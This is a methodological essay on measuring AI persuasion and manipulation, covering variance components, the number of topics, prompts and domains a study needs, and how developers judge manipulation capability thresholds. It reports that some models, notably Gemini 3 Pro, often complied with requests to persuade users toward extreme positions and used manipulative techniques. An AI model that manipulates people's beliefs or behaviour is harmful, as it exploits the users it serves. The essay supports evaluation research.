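The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. It changed Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate by about 65 percentage points but made no visible difference to the other two models, whose rates were already near zero. This interaction between model and setting affects the main comparison, because Gemini 3 Pro looks far worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at the low setting and slightly better at the high one. Judging fairly whether the newer model is worse would require results for both models at both settings.

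Gemini 3 Pro still complied with three-quarters of the requests when the prompt omitted the two sentences that described the task as research and told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Kowal and colleagues conclude that prompt changes affect the exact rate but not the overall picture. That is reasonable when one model is near 90% and the others are near zero, but a shift of 15 points could change the order of models with closer scores.

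Rates also varied widely between releases of the same model. After Kowal and colleagues reported their first results to Google, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics than earlier versions. Rates for later Gemini Pro releases rose and fell with no overall trend. Evaluations on these topics therefore need to score a dated release with stated settings, because a score for "Gemini 2.5 Pro" in general has little meaning.

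Google DeepMind's count of manipulative techniques and the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, at its low reasoning setting, both gave Gemini 3 Pro a higher propensity score than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This agreement is mild evidence that two quite different measures are measuring something in common, but it comes from a single pair of models.

### Simulated participants

The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval uses a simulated user partly because researchers can't ethically let a model persuade real people to commit violence. Kowal and colleagues argue that AI models can't reliably simulate human beliefs, so the eval scores only what the persuading model writes, regardless of whether the simulated user changes its mind.

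A persuading model responds to what the user writes, so an unrealistic simulated user can cause unrealistic behaviour. In Google DeepMind's public policy conversations, the model used manipulative techniques more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real people.

Simulated users may also be too much alike. In the three sample conversations in the 2026 update, every simulated user begins with "I'm really uncomfortable with the idea of". Real people might reply with a joke, a question or one word, or might agree. If one AI model plays all the users in an evaluation, evaluators can't tell, even from 600 topics, how the scores would change with a different simulated user. Using several models as users, with different instructions about how to behave, would let evaluators estimate a variance component for the simulated user.

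Comparisons between models could still be valid with simulated users even if the rates aren't. If simulated users doubled every model's rate, the ranking would stay the same. But the comparisons would be misleading if one model became much more aggressive with a simulated user while another behaved as it does with people. Google DeepMind's comparison doesn't show which of these happens because it tested a single model.

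Researchers could check whether simulated users produce the same model rankings as real ones on harmless topics, where real participants are acceptable. They would run the same models and prompts with both kinds of user, and have the same judges label all the transcripts without knowing which kind took part. With 300 real conversations per model, a rate near 30% would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so five models would need 1,500 people. If the rankings matched, simulated tests on harmful topics would be easier to trust, although researchers would still be assuming that the match holds for harmful topics too.

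## Which sources of variation dominate and how many conditions a study needs

No published G study appears to cover persuasion or manipulation with human participants, so the sizes of the variance components have to come from experiments that each varied a few facets, usually for other reasons. The nearest full G study, in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, covers safety benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the variance. The paper's D study predicts that going from four scaffolds and four benchmarks to eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient from 0.25 to only 0.51.

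### What shifts scores and what reorders models

The table brings together the evidence on each facet. The studies used different scales, so comparisons between rows are rough.

| Facet | What researchers found | Levels or rankings? | How well estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Two American policies differed by 6 to 7 points for every model | Levels; no sign of reordering | Poorly: two or three topics per study. The British data on 707 topics could settle it |
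| Side argued | Arguing for in-state tuition beat arguing against it by 18 points; the gap on the minimum wage was 3 | Levels, and perhaps rankings | Poorly: each side had a different audience |
| Domain | Odds ratios for flipped beliefs ran from 1.42 in health to 3.44 in finance | Levels; rankings unknown | Very poorly: three domains, one model, unequal controls |
| Participants | Ratings vary by about 16 points between people. Prolific users moved more than registered voters | Levels | Well for individuals, poorly for sources of recruits |
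| Country | Gaps of 2.9 points in a US election and about 10 in Canada and Poland | Levels; rankings nearly untested | Very poorly: one election per country |
| Setting | 1 point for covert persuasion, 21 for an open conversation | Levels; rankings unknown | The gap is clear, but on one topic, and its cause is not |
| Prompt | Supplying facts added 2.3 points in Britain but cost GPT-5 9.4 in the US | Both | Fairly well for levels; two prompts for rankings of leading models |
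| Model | Standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.6 points among leading models | This is what the score describes | Poorly: four models at a time |
| Judge (propensity only) | The largest source of error on a safety benchmark | Both | Three to nine judges, none labelling manipulation |

Scores vary less between leading models than across almost any other factor in the table. The setting has produced the largest gap in score levels, followed by the position argued and then the topic. An evaluator who wants to know how much a model influences people should choose a setting, report it, and use the rest of the budget to test a wide sample of positions.

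In experiments on people, the prompt is the only facet that has clearly changed how leading models rank. Topic has not, but the evidence comes from only two policies. There is no evidence from people on whether domain changes the ranking, because Akbulut and colleagues tested a single model. There is very little evidence on country. Lin and colleagues used 12 models in their election experiments, but their results for the two model families tested in both Canada and Poland were too imprecise to show whether the order changes.

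Model rankings changed a good deal from one safety benchmark to another, which is a reason not to assume that rankings hold across domains. Those benchmarks test different kinds of behaviour, so moving between them is more like moving from finance to health than from one policy to another in the same country.

### Why a few conditions cannot measure their own variance

Suppose a researcher measures a model's effect on n topics and finds a variance of s² between them. If the true effects follow a normal distribution and sampling error is negligible, the 95% interval for the true variance runs from

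(n − 1)s² / χ²(0.975) to (n − 1)s² / χ²(0.025)

where the two χ² values are cut-offs of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The table gives the interval as a multiple of the estimate.

| Conditions | Interval for the variance | Interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 to about 1,000 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.27 to 39 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
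| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

With three conditions, an estimated standard deviation of 2 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1 to nearly 13 points. Recruiting more participants doesn't narrow this range, because the table already assumes enough participants to measure each condition perfectly. The range narrows fastest between two and ten conditions, and most AI persuasion experiments stop within that span.

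These intervals are optimistic if a few topics have unusually large effects, because the distribution then isn't normal and a small sample will probably miss those topics. Sampling error also adds uncertainty. *Topic Sampling* (Rainey, Clifford and Leeper, 2023) tested its hierarchical model on a set of topics with a true standard deviation of 0.25. The model estimated it at 0.19, with a 90% interval from 0.11 to 0.26.

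Interactions are easier to estimate than main effects. With four models and ten topics, the topic component has 9 degrees of freedom, while the model-topic interaction has 3 × 9 = 27, nearly as many as the topic component would have with 30 topics. In Kishore's simulated example, three AI models scored 120 pieces of writing. The interval for how much the models differed in severity ran from about a quarter of the estimate to 54 times it, while the interval for the interaction between models and pieces of writing ran only from 0.8 to 1.2 times the estimate. A study with only a few models can therefore measure how stable their ranking is across topics if it has many topics.

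A study also needs repeated measurements in each combination to separate an interaction from noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains that when a benchmark has only one graded answer per model and question, researchers can't distinguish a model's particular strength on that question from a lucky guess. In a persuasion experiment, the participants in each combination provide the repeated measurements. Their ratings show how much noise to expect, and any variation beyond that is the interaction.

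Small studies often produce negative estimates of variance components, though a true variance can't be negative. This happens when the observed spread is smaller than the noise the analyst subtracts from it. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the usual convention of replacing such estimates with zero.

Two of the most important figures for persuasion are zeros of this kind. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, the model-topic variation was 0.13, about 0.9 less than sampling error should have produced. In their second study, the estimate for lasting differences between models was −0.9 once the analysis counted the prompt as a source of error. Both studies were too small to detect these components, so the zeros don't show that the true values are zero.

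### How many topics a score needs

The two-topic components from the first study by Chen and colleagues were 2.98 for models (a standard deviation of 1.7 points), 22.25 for topics (4.7 points) and 0.13 for everything left over. For a study with n_t topics, the dependability coefficient is:

Φ = 2.98 / (2.98 + 22.25/n_t + 0.13/n_t)

| Topics | Absolute error (points) | Relative error (points) | Dependability |
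|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.87 |

The table assumes a study has enough participants that they contribute negligible error. On these figures, one topic is nearly enough to rank the models, but estimating how persuasive each model is takes about 30 topics.

The second study, which used newer models and both sides of each policy, gives almost the same dependability as the first, although its variance components are quite different. Positions had a standard deviation of 7.4 points instead of 4.7, but the models also differed more from one another. The dependability coefficient is 0.10 with one position, 0.53 with ten and 0.78 with thirty. The agreement between the studies is partly luck, because both sets of variance components are estimated very imprecisely.

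Relative error is a bigger concern in the second study, where the variation left after accounting for models and positions was 4.6, compared with 0.13 in the first. Some of it is sampling error, since each combination of model and position had only about 300 people. Without correcting for that, the generalizability coefficient is 0.59 with one position and 0.94 with ten. A ranking study therefore needs several positions too, though far fewer than a study of levels.

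Everything in the first table depends on the topic component, which is estimated from the difference between two topics. The next table keeps the model component at 2.98 and varies the standard deviation between topics.

| Standard deviation between topics | Φ, 1 topic | Φ, 10 topics | Φ, 30 topics | Topics for Φ = 0.80 | Topics for a margin of ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 3 | 3 |
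| 3 points | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 12 | 9 |
| 4.7 points | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 30 | 22 |
| 7 points | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 66 | 48 |

The lowest value is the largest spread between advertisements in the American campaign archive, and the highest is the rough estimate from the experiment with three policies. Across that range, the number of topics needed for a coefficient of 0.80 goes from 3 to 66. Evaluators can't choose sensibly between those numbers on the present evidence, which is why the unpublished spread across the 707 British topics matters so much.

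The last column is usually the more useful target because the margin of error does not depend on which models the study included.

### Rankings need more prompts than topics

The same calculation applies to prompts. Treating the two prompts in the first study by Chen and colleagues as conditions gives a variance component of 1.5 for models and 3.9 for the model-prompt interaction, including some sampling error.

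The generalizability coefficient is then 0.28 with one prompt, 0.61 with four and 0.80 with about ten. In the second study, where GPT-5 fell from first place to last, the interaction component was 17.6 and the model component was the negative estimate already mentioned. On those figures, no number of prompts would produce a dependable ranking, because there was no consistent difference between the models.

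Both calculations use the same two prompts, one of which works poorly with OpenAI's models. The eight prompts in the British experiments might produce a smaller interaction. Even so, the current evidence for adding prompts to a ranking study is stronger than the evidence for adding topics. Prompts are also easier to add, since a new one takes an afternoon to write and the researcher can divide the same participants among more prompts.

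A claim limited to a single named prompt avoids the problem. A test for misuse has a different problem, because it should report each model's best score across many prompts, and the best of ten noisy results is too high on average. The researcher should therefore choose the best prompt with one group of participants and measure its effect with another.

### What a new topic is worth

Adding topics or participants uses more of a study's budget. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the D study as the problem of getting the highest coefficient for a fixed budget. This problem has a simple solution when the goal is to estimate a model's average effect across topics.

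Let k be the number of topics and n the number of people per topic. Each topic costs c_t to prepare and each person costs c_p, so the total cost is k(c_t + n·c_p). If σ_t² is the variance between topics and V is the variance that one participant contributes, the variance of the average effect is (σ_t² + V/n)/k. Multiplying the two expressions removes k, and only two terms in the result depend on n:

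σ_t²·c_p·n + V·c_t/n

The first grows with n and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

n = √(c_t/c_p × V/σ_t²)

With half the participants in a control group, V is four times the variance of participants' answers. In the party-cue experiment, V was 4 × 1.87², or 14.0, and the variance between topics was 0.18², or 0.0324. If adding a topic costs as much as recruiting ten participants, the best number of participants per topic is √(10 × 14.0/0.0324), or about 66.

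The formula for the number of people per topic does not include the budget, so a researcher with twice the money should test twice as many topics and keep the number of people per topic the same. Most experimenters instead use extra money to recruit more people for the topics they already have.

The next table shows how much precision a researcher loses by departing from the rule. It uses the party-cue values and a budget that would pay for 2,000 participants, and assumes as before that each topic costs as much as ten participants.

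| Topics | People per topic | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,990 | 0.199 |
| 5 | 390 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 190 | 0.103 |
| 25 | 70 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.120 |

Using 10 to 50 topics gives a result within about 7% of the best, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. Using a single topic doubles the standard error.

Studies of conversations with AI probably need even fewer people per topic. If ratings are as noisy as in the British experiments, with a standard deviation of 16 points, the rule gives about 20 people when topics differ by 5 points and about 67 when they differ by only 1.5. Both figures are for estimating the average across topics. Twenty people per topic are too few to give a usable result for any single topic, and a study that also has to measure interactions needs many more.

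### New domains and countries cost far more

Adding a new domain takes more work than adding a new policy topic, which may need only a statement and someone to check it. Akbulut and colleagues needed a new decision, new cards and two new behavioural tasks for each of their three domains. They also gathered 5,401 annotations on 499 model responses to check their automated judge on public policy alone.

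Adding a country takes extra work. The researchers changed the policies, currencies and supposed charities, and had to recruit in each country. In their acknowledgements, they thank one person for help with data collection in the UK and the US, and fifteen for help in India. This is a crude measure of effort, but it suggests that the third country took much more work than the second.

The study's costs are unpublished, so any calculation needs an assumption. For flipped beliefs under explicit steering, the log odds ratios had an estimated variance of 0.18 between domains. With about 2,250 people per domain in the steering and card groups, each domain's log odds ratio had a sampling variance of about 0.017. If a new domain costs as much as 1,000 participants, the rule gives roughly 460 people per domain.

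On that assumption, the budget for three domains with 2,250 people each would have covered six domains with about 620 each. The standard error of the average across domains would fall by about a fifth. The estimate of how much domains vary would improve more. The upper limit for the standard deviation would fall from more than six times the estimate to about two and a half times.

The variance of 0.18 comes from only three domains, so the figure of 460 could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The direction of the advice is more reliable, because nine experiments with about 1,100 people each measured every combination of domain and country quite precisely but left the variation between domains almost unknown.

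### Designs for different claims

The number of conditions a study needs depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. The participant numbers below are based on a standard deviation of 16 points in ratings, after adjusting for participants' initial answers. For claims about detecting a difference, they are also based on an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Claim | Topics | Models and prompts | Participants |
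|---|---|---|---|
| This model can change people's minds | One, chosen because it should show a large effect | One of each | About 320, to detect 5 points |
| One model is more persuasive than another | About 10, the same for every model, with both sides | All the models with 8 to 10 prompts, or only the prompt that the claim names | About 1,000 per model, to detect a gap of 2 points |
| This model moves people by a certain amount on average | At least 30, drawn at random, with both sides | One model; one named prompt or several | About 2,000, for a margin of ±2.3 points |
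| The result holds in several named countries or domains | At least 10 in each, shared between countries where possible | The same models and prompts everywhere | The numbers above, for each country or domain |
| The result holds in countries or domains generally | At least 10 in each | The same models and prompts everywhere | The same again, in at least 10 countries or domains |

The ±2.3-point margin is based on topics having a standard deviation of 5 points and half the participants being controls. The figure of 1,000 people per model accounts only for sampling error. A large model-prompt interaction would make a 2-point gap harder to detect, regardless of the number of participants.

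The study by Akbulut and colleagues aims for the fourth row, but it covered only three policy topics per country and one financial decision. None of the human experiments comes close to the last row. Testing in ten countries would be expensive but possible for a group of institutes working together. Testing ten domains would be harder, because each needs its own believable task, fair control and measure of behaviour.

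### A crossed pilot that someone could run now

Researchers could reanalyze the British data to estimate the standard deviation between topics at almost no cost, before recruiting any participants. That estimate would replace the weakest number in the calculations above. The British data are less useful for estimating how current models interact with topics and prompts, because all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

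A pilot could fill that gap with materials that already exist.

1. Draw 24 topics at random from the published British list of 697.
2. Choose four current models from different developers.
3. Give each model the eight prompts from the British experiments, perhaps replacing the weakest with an instruction to use manipulative tactics.
4. Recruit 3,840 British adults for conversations. For each one, a computer picks the model, topic, prompt and side at random, which puts about five people in each combination of the first three.
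5. Recruit another 960 people as controls, 40 for each topic.

The total is 4,800 participants, fewer than the 6,157 in the second study by Chen and colleagues. Five people per combination is acceptable because nobody would interpret a single combination. Each model would have 960 conversations, each pairing of model and prompt 120, and each pairing of model and topic 40.

Assigning the side at random also makes the control groups less important. The average effect over both sides of a topic is half the difference between the average ratings of people who heard the case for it and people who heard the case against it, so the control group's rating cancels out. Researchers still need the control groups to tell whether one side is easier to argue than the other.

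With 24 topics, the interval for the standard deviation between topics would run from about 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate, before allowing for sampling error. The pilot would have about an 80% chance of detecting a model-topic interaction with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, or a model-prompt interaction of 1.5 points. The interaction in Chen and colleagues' second study was about 4 points, and the pilot would almost certainly detect one that large. With only four models, it would still give a very poor estimate of how much models differ in general, so the researchers should treat the models as fixed.

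A standard mixed model can estimate all the components at once, even when the combinations have unequal numbers of people. In Kishore's simulated data, deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001. The researchers should also publish the effect for each topic and the spread across topics, as Clifford and Rainey advise, so that others can run D studies for their own purposes.

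The same transcripts could be used for a G study of propensity for little extra money. Three judges, each using three versions of the judging prompt, would produce 34,560 labels if each label covered a whole conversation. For the safety benchmark, Messing projected that three judges and three prompts would bring most of the possible gain in precision at nine times the cost of one judge and one prompt. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats would cut the standard error by only another 5% and raise the cost to 120 times that of one judge and one prompt. The pilot could also test whether particular judges favour particular models, because every judge would label every model's conversations.

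Messing also found that a small pilot pointed to the same improvements as a full run eight times as large. But the pilot used automated labels, which are much less noisy than people's opinions. In a human pilot, a large variance component would reliably show where to spend money in the next study, but a small one might only mean that the pilot failed to detect the variation.

A second stage could repeat the pilot with American participants. The British list leaves out topics too specific to Britain to make sense in the US, so most of the 24 should be usable with light editing. With every model, prompt and topic tested in both countries, the researchers could check whether the models rank in the same order in each. The comparisons of India, Britain and the US could not test this because they used a single model. Data from two countries would still provide almost no information about how much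 results vary between countries in general. Estimating that would require testing the same 24 topics in eight or more other places, with a few hundred people in each.

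## Whether results from one domain can justify a capability threshold

Developers have to add safeguards to a model that reaches a capability threshold, but can usually release it without them if it falls short. A strong result in one domain may be enough to show that a model has reached the threshold, but a weak result is much poorer evidence that it hasn't, because the model may do better in an untested domain.

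### What the thresholds compare

Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this critical capability level (CCL) if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a baseline without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

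The definition does not name the high-stakes contexts, and it is unclear whether a model has to be effective in all of them or only one. Requiring only one fits the purpose better, since the level is about misuse and someone misusing a model can pick the context. The definition also contains no number. In practice, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn that a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

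In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL. The main evidence was the 610-person British study, in which the model beat the flashcards on most measures but was no clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company reported that the results did not come near its alert thresholds, which it did not publish. The study's behavioural measures, petitions and donations, match those of the public policy tasks in the later nine studies. The published evidence of efficacy behind the judgment therefore seems to come from one domain in one country.

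Outside testers also gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This test covered more subjects than the human study, but it measured what the model will write, not whether anyone believes it. Google DeepMind relied mainly on efficacy to judge whether the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL), so Gemini 3 Pro's more frequent use of manipulative techniques did not change the conclusion.

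Google DeepMind's assessments have since grown. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) spends about eleven pages assessing this CCL, more than it spends on the equivalent assessment for weapons or cyberattacks. The whole manipulation section for Gemini 3 Pro took about three. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dual-use capabilities.

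European rules focus on harm rather than a change in opinion. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A single seriously harmful use could meet that test, even if the system is harmless elsewhere. Developers who sign the Code define their own levels of acceptable risk.

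Experiments cannot measure significant harm directly, because causing it would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues used low-stakes choices as an indicator, so every result has to generalize from low stakes to high stakes as well as from one domain to another. King writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, including conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence.

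OpenAI used to have a persuasion threshold. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* describes how the company combined findings about GPT-4o that differed between modalities, such as text and voice, into a single medium-risk label. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would address the risk through usage policies and misuse investigations. Under that version of the framework, no persuasion score in any domain triggers a safeguard.

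### Why "not crossed" needs more evidence

If manipulation in any one serious domain is enough to cross the threshold, results from a single domain can show that a model has crossed it. A model that reliably talks people out of their savings is dangerous even if it has no influence on how they vote. But the result has to be sound within that domain. Gemini 3 Pro's odds ratio of 4.76 in finance came from one decision about invented funds, with a weak set of cards as the control, so it is poor evidence that the model can manipulate people's financial decisions in general. Testing several financial topics against a stronger control would be enough to settle that, without testing health or politics.

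The claim that a model has not crossed covers every domain in which it might be dangerous, including those nobody tested. Suppose an evaluator draws domains at random and finds the model below the line in all of them. If a share p of all domains is actually above the line, the chance of missing them in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the result leaves plausible:

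p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model is below the capability threshold in all three of three randomly chosen domains, it could still be above the threshold in up to 63% of domains, at 95% confidence. This upper limit falls to 26% with ten domains and 10% with thirty, and getting it under 5% takes 59. The calculation assumes that the evaluator can tell for certain whether the model is above the threshold in each domain tested, so the real limits are higher.

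Developers don't choose domains at random. Google DeepMind concentrated on those where its experts thought severe harm was most likely. If experts can identify the most dangerous domains, a low score in those is better evidence than the formula allows. But nobody has yet shown that experts can predict where a model will be most effective, which is a separate question from how much is at stake. Health was one of the three high-stakes domains in the nine studies, and the model had its smallest advantage over the cards there.

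The negative verdict also has the greater practical consequences. Under the Google DeepMind framework, a model that reaches none of the listed levels counts as an acceptable risk for release, on the grounds that it shouldn't have the capabilities needed to cause severe harm. But if the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards. It initially gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think this label for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, then decided after further analysis that the model had not reached the level.

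By the same standard, evidence on manipulation would have to exclude a dangerous level of influence in domains such as companionship or mental health, and a British study of petitions and donations can't do that alone. The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro may well be right, since outperforming a set of flashcards is far from causing harm on a severe scale. But that argument depends on the size of the company's safety margin, which readers can't check without knowing the alert threshold.

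### From one topic to the next

Even within a single domain, a score on one topic only weakly predicts the score on the next. Suppose the effects of the hypothetical model that moved people by 14 points on road charging vary across topics with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, as in the first American study of the minimum wage and in-state tuition. The effect on either the tested topic or the next one can be above or below the model's average, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4.7 × √2, or 6.6 points. The 95% range for the next topic therefore runs from about 1 point to 27, before accounting for sampling error.

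Testing k topics changes the multiplier from √2 to √(1 + 1/k). The table shows what an average of 14 points would imply.

| Topics tested | 95% range for the average of all topics | 95% range for one new topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 23 | 1 to 27 |
| 10 | 11 to 17 | 4 to 24 |
| 30 | 12 to 16 | 5 to 23 |

Testing more topics soon makes the average precise, but the predicted range for a new topic stays wide because the effect itself varies by topic. Even if the model's average effect were known to be exactly 14 points, about one topic in ten would still have an effect above 20 points.

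The width of the range predicted for a new topic depends heavily on the standard deviation between topics, which researchers have estimated from only two topics. If it were 1.5 points, a score of 14 on one topic would give a range of 10 to 18 for the next. If it were 7 points, the range would be −5 to 33, so the model could move people slightly in the opposite direction from the one intended. These ranges apply only to topics within the same domain. A new domain adds its own variation, and the three domains tested so far barely limit how large that variation could be.

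### Distance from the line

An evaluator often doesn't need a precise score, only to know which side of a line it falls on. Brennan recommends the dependability coefficient for absolute judgments of this sort, but the ordinary version takes no account of where the line is. A variant that Brennan and Michael Kane proposed in 1977 does:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(m) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(m) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

Here λ is the cut-off, μ is the models' average score, and σ²(Δ) is the absolute error variance. The squared distance between the average and the cut-off appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the index rises as the cut-off moves away from the average.

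In the first study by Chen and colleagues, the average effect was 16.9 points, the variance component for models was 2.98, and the absolute error variance with one topic was about 22.4. For a cut-off of 20 points, the squared distance is about 9.4 and the index is 12.3/34.7, or 0.36. The next table gives the index for other cut-offs, all of which are invented because no developer has published a threshold in points.

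| Cut-off | 1 topic | 10 topics | 30 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 20 points | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 25 points | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 30 points | 0.89 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

One topic gives a dependable answer when the threshold is 30. When the threshold is 17, almost exactly the average model's score, the index is the same as the ordinary coefficient and reaches 0.80 only with 30 topics.

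This is somewhat circular, because an evaluator can safely use few topics only if the models are far from the threshold, and the evaluator needs the topics to measure that distance. The average of 16.9 comes from two topics, so the choice of topics alone gives it a standard error of about 3.3 points, and the true average could plausibly be above 20.

The index also describes a group of models and treats both kinds of mistake alike. For a decision about one model, it is simpler to require that the top of its margin of error be below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 points and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that the model's average is lower. With a standard deviation of 4.7 points between topics, the score has to be at least 1.645 × 4.7/√k points below the threshold, where k is the number of topics. A model that averages 14 can pass with two topics, while one that averages 18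 needs 15 topics and one that averages 19 needs 60. These numbers assume that earlier research provides a reliable standard deviation, since two topics can't, and that there are enough participants to make their contribution to the error negligible.

An evaluator could therefore start with a few topics and add more only if the score is close to the threshold. The decision rule has to account for these repeated checks, or the evaluator will eventually get a pass by luck. Setting the maximum number of topics in advance and using a slightly stricter margin at each check would deal with this.

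### False alarms

Testing more domains makes an alarming result more likely to occur by chance. If a developer tests ten domains and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A company might reasonably object that under an "any domain" rule, the more thoroughly it tests, the more likely it is to add unnecessary safeguards to a harmless model.

How serious this is depends on what triggers an alarm. If the developer counts any statistically significant advantage over a control group, false alarms will be common, and so will alarms over real but trivial effects. If the score must be significantly above a threshold for dangerous influence, the 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a domain whose true effect is exactly at the threshold. With a standard error of 1 point, a domain whose true effect is 5 points below the threshold would almost never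 trigger an alarm.

Where false alarms are still a concern, the standard correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten domains, testing each at the 0.5% level holds the overall rate to 5%. Each domain then needs about 1.9 times as many participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same true excess over the threshold.

Replication requires less testing because it applies only to the domains flagged by the first test. If both the first test and the repeat use the 5% level, a domain exactly at the threshold has a 0.25% chance of failing both, and for ten such domains the chance of any confirmed false alarm is about 2.5%. A repeat can also miss a real danger, so it should be larger than the original. With twice the participants, it would confirm about 97% of the real excesses that the first study had an 80% chance of detecting. It also needs new topics,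 because if the original topic happened to give unusually high scores, testing it again would reproduce them.

The repeat also gives an unbiased figure for how far over the line the model is, which the developer needs when deciding on safeguards.

Correcting for multiple tests is a mistake when the claim is that the model is below the threshold in every domain, because that claim already requires each domain to pass its own test. If the model is actually above the threshold in one domain, a test at the 5% level will wrongly pass that domain at most 5% of the time, and testing the other domains can't make that error more likely. But requiring every domain to pass does lower a safe model's chance of passing overall. If it has an 80% chance in each of ten domains, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% takes a bit more than twice as many participants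 per domain.

The consequences of a false alarm also matter. When a model reaches an alert threshold at Google DeepMind, internal and external experts assess it more closely, and the company can raise the threshold if it finds that the model is still far from the CCL. The company recommends less strict protection against theft for models that reach the manipulation CCL than for those that reach its AI research CCLs, partly because it expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly and society to have defences against it. A false alarm therefore takes up some staff time and requires another experiment, which seems minor compared with missing a real capability. An evaluator should therefore accept more false alarms at the first stage and rely on replication to remove them.

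### Three ways to choose what to test

Testing each context of use, as Akbulut and colleagues recommend, suits the CCL's wording if the "identified" contexts are a fixed list. The verdict then covers only that list, so the developer should publish the list with the verdict. Otherwise, a reader who sees "CCL not reached" will take it to mean that the model isn't dangerously manipulative in any context. The approach also works less well for misuse than for ordinary use, because people with bad intentions won't keep to the contexts the developer expected.

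Sampling topics at random and averaging the results, as Clifford and colleagues do, would stop a developer from choosing easy topics, whether on purpose or not. Random sampling works well within a domain, where lists of hundreds of topics exist, but there is no comparable list of domains. Even with such a list, a random sample might leave out the few domains that matter most.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor on a fixed set of topics requires by far the fewest resources. Both models argue about the same topics, so only the error in their relative scores matters. A comparison like this was part of the case for clearing Gemini 3 Pro.

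A comparison with an earlier model can't establish that a new model is below a threshold unless someone has already shown that the earlier model was safely below it. Google DeepMind's definition refers to harm relative to a baseline without generative AI, so a result that matches Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't show how far either model is from the threshold.

Small gains can also add up unnoticed. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models has only a 15% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. If each of five successive releases gains 1 point, and the developer compares each with its predecessor in a new study of this size, there is about a 44% chance that none of the studies finds a significant increase. The fifth release would be 5 points more persuasive than the original model. A direct comparison between those two would almost certainly detect the gap, so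 the developer should compare every new release with the original model as well as with its predecessor.

Deciding when to reassess a model has a similar weakness. For later versions of a model, Google DeepMind checks for changes in features such as size and in scores on general capability benchmarks, and may also run lighter versions of its risk tests. In the British experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasion, and a general benchmark might not detect that difference. A short human experiment on the fixed set of topics would be a better way to decide when a new assessment is needed.

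A fixed set of topics is best for monitoring successive releases, and random topics within each named domain are best for estimating how close a model is to the capability threshold. A developer could do both in one study by testing each release on the same ten topics plus ten new ones. If the model improved much more on the repeated topics than on the new ones, the gain might be specific to the repeated set, perhaps because training material contained discussions of it.

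### The average domain or the worst one

Suppose a model moves people by 8 points in each of five domains and by 26 in a sixth. Its average is 11 points, below a threshold of 20, but anyone who wants to misuse it can use it in the sixth domain. Adding more domains where the model has little effect would lower the average further and make the model look safer.

A regulator estimating how much a popular chatbot shifts opinion across a whole population needs the average effect, weighted by how often people discuss each subject. A misuse threshold is better based on the domain where manipulation would do the most harm, because the user picks the domain. That may not be the domain with the largest effect, since a 26-point effect on which film people watch matters less than an 8-point effect on whether they take their medicine. A lower threshold would be reasonable for domains where mistakes do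 serious harm or are hard to reverse, as the phrase "additional expected harm" in the CCL also implies.

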